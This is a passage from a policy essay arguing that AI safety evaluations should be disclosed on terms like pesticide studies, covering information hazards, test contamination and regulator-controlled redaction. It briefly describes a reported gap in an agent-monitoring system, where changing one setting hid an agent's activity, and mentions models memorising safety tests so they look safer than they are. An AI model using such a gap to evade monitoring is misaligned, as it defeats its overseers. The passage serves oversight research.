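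Reporting to the government would address much of McCandlish's objection, since officials can read about a research method without competing with the company. But it may also make developers less willing to let evaluators in. Developers already have some reason to worry about private reports. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's records could end up in a lawsuit the same way. A contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows it, and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but it can't exempt the records from disclosure.

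These assessments remain voluntary, and Charnock and colleagues note that a well-intentioned company could expose itself to legal and reputational trouble by inviting evaluators in, while a rival that refuses them avoids that risk.

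## Whether AI safety evaluations should be released on similar terms

The case for treating AI evaluations like pesticide studies is an argument from analogy:

1. The company that gains from a favourable result pays for the study, and usually runs it or chooses who does.
2. The result informs decisions that affect the public.
3. Outside readers find mistakes and doubtful interpretations that the company missed.
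4. No difference between the two kinds of study outweighs these similarities.
5. Governments should therefore release AI evaluations on terms similar to those for pesticide and chemical studies.

The first three premises hold up fairly well. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

### The three similarities

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) states the first premise bluntly, calling developers' self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". It argues that developers design their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. That goes too far, because a developer whose model helped with an attack would suffer too, and so has some reason to want accurate results. Its incentives are also more mixed than a pesticide company's. Evidence that a weedkiller causes tumours never helps to sell it, but a high score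 on a biology test may impress a drug company that is choosing a model. Still, the developer pays for the test, designs it and wants to release the model, which is enough to support the premise.

AI evaluations mostly help developers decide whether to release their own models, whereas a rat study helps a regulator decide whether to approve a weedkiller. Customers and governments also use AI evaluation results, for instance to prepare defences before a dangerous ability becomes common. The lack of an approval process is also a reason for more openness, because in the United States a model can go on sale without any official having read the full evaluation.

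There is some evidence for the third premise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the chemistry and biology tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the tests asks a model to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation that designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the difference. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

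In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the published scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. At least one of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

These discoveries are less significant than a missing brain study, and three reports are a small sample. But in both cases, a reader of the developer's report could have underestimated the model. The missing details were an answer format and the experts' scores, and publishing them would not have helped criminals.

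Reed and colleagues checked the reports against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and campaign groups. It has 28 criteria, such as whether the report gives the number of questions and the uncertainty in the score. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer can meet all of them with a bad test. At least one of the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison at least partly. None gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. All three people who did the comparison had helped to write STREAM, so the comparison isn't an independent test of whether the standard has the right criteria.

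### Details that could help an attacker

Publishing a biology evaluation could be more dangerous than publishing a rat study that shows a chemical damages the liver, because readers of the evaluation might learn how to rescue a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. The hazardous material is mostly in the test questions, the model's answers and the tricks testers used to get past the safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

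Computer security researchers have long distrusted secrecy as protection. They usually report a flaw to the company privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that AI needs a clear procedure of this kind, possibly with a government body as intermediary. It also notes that many AI companies' terms of service discourage such research, and that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

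Delayed publication works well for flaws that a company can fix. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe a gap that METR found in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity. Publishing these details while the gap was open would be reckless, but publishing them after a fix could help other developers check their own systems.

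Nobody can patch a biological virus the way a developer patches software, so instructions for making one more dangerous should stay redacted for as long as they would be useful to an attacker, which may be decades.

Neither kind of detail justifies withholding a whole report. STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that party in the report. This is sensible for a voluntary standard, but the developer still decides what is sensitive.

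Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer is withholding a result because of an honest security concern or because it is embarrassing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that publishing details of internal security could create security problems, but that developers may also be reluctant to publish stress tests that show their safeguards are weak. One developer's framework promises to publish its evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. Stelling and colleagues wanted more detailed redaction criteria, set in advance, to limit the developer's discretion.

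A government body with expertise in biological and computer security should make the final decision after hearing from the developer. It should be able to withhold a passage even if the developer is willing to publish it, because publishing a usable attack mostly hurts other people, unlike a pesticide company's release of its own trade secret. Publication in one country also exposes every other country. Bommasani and colleagues cite American pesticide regulation as a success, but caution that governments can confine pesticides within borders far more easily than computing technology.

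### Test questions that models can memorise

Publishing an AI test can help later models pass it, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes the questions and answers, a model may give the right answer from memory. Rat studies don't have this problem, because publishing one doesn't change how rats respond in later studies.

Suppose a test has 48 questions and a model would normally get 47% of them right. If it has memorised the answers to 16, it gets those right along with about 15 of the other 32, and its score rises to about 65%. The developer may then restrict a model that is less capable than it looks. The error is more dangerous in a test of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help with an attack, because a model that has memorised the expected answers will look safer than it is.

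This is a good reason to restrict access to the full set of questions, but not to withhold the score or a description of the test. Reed and colleagues think publishing a single question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test, and can still show readers what the test involves. The Claude Opus 4 report, for example, gave the result of a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Publishing one question with the dangerous words removed would have helped them tell which.

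The organisation that wrote the test can judge better than the developer when leaked questions would spoil it. It is often separate from the developer, as SecureBio was for the virology test, and may want to use the same questions on several companies' models. But a test's author can have something to hide, such as a faulty answer key. Vetted researchers should therefore be able to read the full test, and a regulator should settle disputes. Once a test is too easy to be useful, the author can publish the harmless questions.

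### What a competitor could learn

The free-riding argument barely applies to AI, because no company gets a licence by citing a rival's evaluation. AI evaluations therefore do not need a period of exclusive use or a right to compensation.

A competitor could still learn something from the methods. To find out how capable a model is, testers give it tools, break the task into steps and let it try several times. Some of these techniques may also improve a commercial product, which Reed and colleagues suggest as one reason the three reports said so little about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that if a company revealed how much computing power it was devoting to AI research, its competitors might speed up too.

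As in the hypothetical hacking test, these concerns support redacting a particular technique or figure, but not the result. Even if the regulator accepts that a competitor could use the passage, readers can still be told that the testers used an undisclosed technique and how much it raised the score.

### Whether a duty to publish would discourage testing

A company that must publish bad results may prefer not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each company can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are only partly suspicious of silence, because a silent company may not have tested its product.

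Suppose a test costs $1 million and good and bad results are equally likely. A good result brings the company an extra $3 million, and a bad one costs it $2 million if the public learns of it. When disclosure is voluntary, the company can keep a bad result private, so the test is worth $1.5 million to it on average. That is more than the test costs, so the company runs it. When disclosure is mandatory, the possible loss lowers the average to $500,000, which is less than the test costs, so the company doesn't test and has no results to publish.

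Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of existing information, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to gather more of it. In their model, the two rules would work equally well if companies had to compensate customers for all harm, whether or not they had been careless. But no AI developer could pay for the harm from a pandemic, so this result doesn't extend to AI risks of that size.

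They also assume in their model that customers bear the harm and therefore care about the risk. Someone who uses an AI model to write emails has little reason to pay more for one that can't help build a weapon. Good results on such tests may therefore bring in few sales. If so, developers must be testing mainly for other reasons, such as legal duties, past promises and fear of an accident. A duty to publish might not weaken those reasons much, but nobody appears to have measured how such a duty affects AI developers.

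A duty to disclose test results can discourage companies from testing, but pesticide law mostly avoids this problem by making the tests compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate, it should also require disclosure, because the duty to disclose couldn't then reduce testing. In practice, governments know too little to list every useful test. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

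Any list of compulsory AI tests will have similar gaps, and curious employees will find some of the most important dangers by trying things that aren't on it. It is probably best to treat compulsory and voluntary tests differently. A regulator would choose the compulsory tests, and developers would publish the results when they release the model. For voluntary tests, the regulator would get the full results promptly, and the public would get a summary six months later, or sooner if the regulator decided that a result revealed a serious danger. This gives developers some time to fix a problem before the public learns of it, which should make them less afraid of looking for one. The deterrent effect therefore supports delaying the publication of some results, but not letting developers refuse to publish them, since they would then release only the favorable ones.

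### Few standard methods and short-lived results

Pesticide laboratories follow published guidelines for common types of study, so an expert who reads "two-year rat study" already knows roughly what happened. AI testing has few comparable guidelines. o3 scored 59% on one version of the virology test and 44% on the other, and neither score means much to a reader who doesn't know which version the testers used.

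The lack of standards makes the details of AI safety evaluations more important to publish, and evaluators can improve their methods faster if they can read one another's work. Some developers might object that methods this immature aren't ready for publication because the public will misread the results. McCaslin and colleagues make this argument for publishing in support of STREAM, and they say that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet, so the extra work should be modest.

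AI evaluation results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. Developers could do the same with their own evaluations. A card could state, for example, that a result holds only while the model has no access to laboratory software.

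Even old results are worth publishing, because they show how fast AI models' abilities are growing and whether the developer's earlier predictions were right. But delays have to be short. A one-year wait would be a nuisance for someone studying a pesticide, but for an AI model it could amount to refusal, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The law should therefore set a publication date that the developer can't extend.

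Outside evaluators also have little time to test a model before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that the evaluator Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Citing Longpre and colleagues (2025), they argue that outsiders bring different expertise and methods and can expose blind spots in a company's own tests. Many more people would read a detailed public report, and they could spend months studying it.

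### A biology evaluation, item by item

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027 in a country whose law requires developers to test whether such a model can guide laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The test has 48 questions asking for step-by-step laboratory procedures. The scores below come from sample text that McCaslin and colleagues invented to illustrate STREAM.

| Who took the test | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
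|---|---|---|
| The model, with standard settings | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
| The model, with extra software support | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% |
| The model, with extra software support, more time and the best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |
| Fifteen experts with doctorates | 62% | 51.7–72.3% |

A developer that published only the first score could say that its model was well short of the experts, even though the third score matches theirs. But the third score may overstate what a criminal could achieve with the model, because the testers graded five answers and chose the best, which a criminal couldn't do without the answer key. Readers need both the scores and the method to judge how worrying the model is.

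The developer gives the regulator the complete report by 1 March. Everyone else gets access on the following terms.

| Item | Who may see it | Date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, and which safeguards were switched on | Public | 1 March 2027 | The law, with no exceptions |
| Method: number and type of questions, scoring, graders | Public | 1 March 2027 | The law, with no exceptions |
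| All the average scores, with their uncertainty | Public | 1 March 2027 | The law, with no exceptions |
| Scores for each stage of making a weapon | Regulator only | Review on 1 March 2028 | Regulator |
| Effort spent: staff hours, kinds of tools, time limits, number of attempts | Public | 1 March 2027 | The law; the regulator may approve the redaction of a commercial technique |
| Prompts that got past the safeguards | Regulator only at first, then vetted researchers | When the developer has fixed the weakness; review by 1 September 2027 | Regulator |
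| Expert comparison: number of experts, qualifications, time allowed, scores | Public, without names | 1 March 2027 | The law |
| Two typical questions, with dangerous words removed | Public | 1 March 2027 | Developer proposes; regulator can order changes before release |
| The other test questions | Vetted researchers | 1 April 2027 | Regulator, after hearing from the test's author |
| Transcripts | Vetted researchers | 1 April 2027 | Regulator |
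| Any question or transcript with usable instructions for a weapon | Regulator only | Review every two years | Regulator, with advice from biosecurity experts |

STREAM already calls for most of the public items. The main change is that STREAM relies on the developer to identify sensitive details, while here the law covers the easy cases and the regulator decides the hard ones.

The most debatable item is probably the average score. Criminals could use a high score to decide which model is worth trying, and McCaslin and colleagues recognise that attracting attention can be a hazard. But criminals can already try any model that is on sale, while hospitals, laboratories that sell DNA, and police have no other easy way to learn that the risk has grown. If the safeguards aren't ready, postponing the model's release makes more sense than hiding the score.

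A criminal could use the scores for each stage to decide which steps to ask the model about and which to ask a person about. For example, the scores might show that the model does badly on growing a virus but very well on keeping it stable. The public can judge the overall danger without the stage scores.

The tier for vetted researchers depends on good security and on choosing the researchers fairly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that a malicious or careless evaluator could leak hazardous information or misuse a model with its safeguards removed. They point to precautions from other industries, including background checks, supervised document rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened. Researchers in this tier would only read records, so they wouldn't need to use the unprotected model.

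A panel appointed by the regulator should choose the researchers, since a developer might turn down its critics. The researchers could analyse the transcripts on a secure system like the ones for drug trial data, so they wouldn't have to copy anything by hand. They should be free to publish their conclusions and any supporting statistics. The panel could have two weeks before publication to check the draft for dangerous details, but it shouldn't be able to object to the findings.

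This arrangement is slower and more expensive than letting developers decide, and it needs officials who understand both virology and AI. If a government can't recruit them, a contractor or an independent institute could advise it. The developer could pay for the work through a fee, as long as it doesn't choose the adviser.

### Which pesticide and chemical rules would transfer

Notification would have to change because AI tests are so quick to repeat. A laboratory needs two years for a long-term rat study, but a developer may be able to rerun an AI test in an afternoon and keep going until it likes the result. The developer could notify a regulator of each compulsory test and keep an automatic log of all runs for the regulator to inspect, since notifying it of every trial run would be pointless. The developer should also state in advance which results it would treat as dangerous. In one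 of STREAM's sample texts, an imaginary developer gives its criteria to British and American government institutes before the tests begin.

Under European rules, a company that fails to notify regulators of a pesticide study has its application for approval delayed. That penalty wouldn't work for AI developers if they don't have to apply for approval before releasing a model. An AI regulator would then need the power to impose fines or postpone a release.

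The burden of proof can stay the same for commercial secrets, since the developer knows best what a competitor could do with them. A claim that release would endanger the public shouldn't fail just because the developer argued it badly, so the regulator should investigate such claims itself.

The emergency rule needs the most care, because publishing evidence that an AI model is dangerous may help someone to use it, whereas evidence that a pesticide is dangerous usually helps people to avoid it. The regulator should be able to override a commercial claim and warn the public at once, while leaving out the instructions for an attack. American pesticide law gives a company at least ten days' notice even when the danger is imminent, which is too long when a cyberattack could spread in hours.

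| Rule | Does it transfer? | What it would look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study notification | With changes | The developer notifies the regulator of compulsory tests before running them, logs every run, and faces fines or a postponed release if it doesn't |
| Closed list of confidential items | With changes | The list covers training methods, valuable testing techniques, unpublished test questions and details useful to an attacker; the regulator updates it every year |
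| Burden of proof on the claimant | As it is, for commercial secrets | The developer shows how a competitor could use the information; the regulator judges public danger for itself |
| Expiry of claims | With changes | Commercial claims expire after one year, not ten, unless the developer renews them; instructions for weapons stay secret, with regular reviews |
| Override for urgent risk | With changes | The regulator can publish a warning and the main findings immediately, but not the means of attack |
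| Limits on relying on a study to win approval | Not at all | There is no approval for a competitor to win |
| Limits on what readers may do | With changes | Vetted researchers may not leak dangerous details or train models on the test questions, but anyone may criticise, re-analyse and quote the public report |
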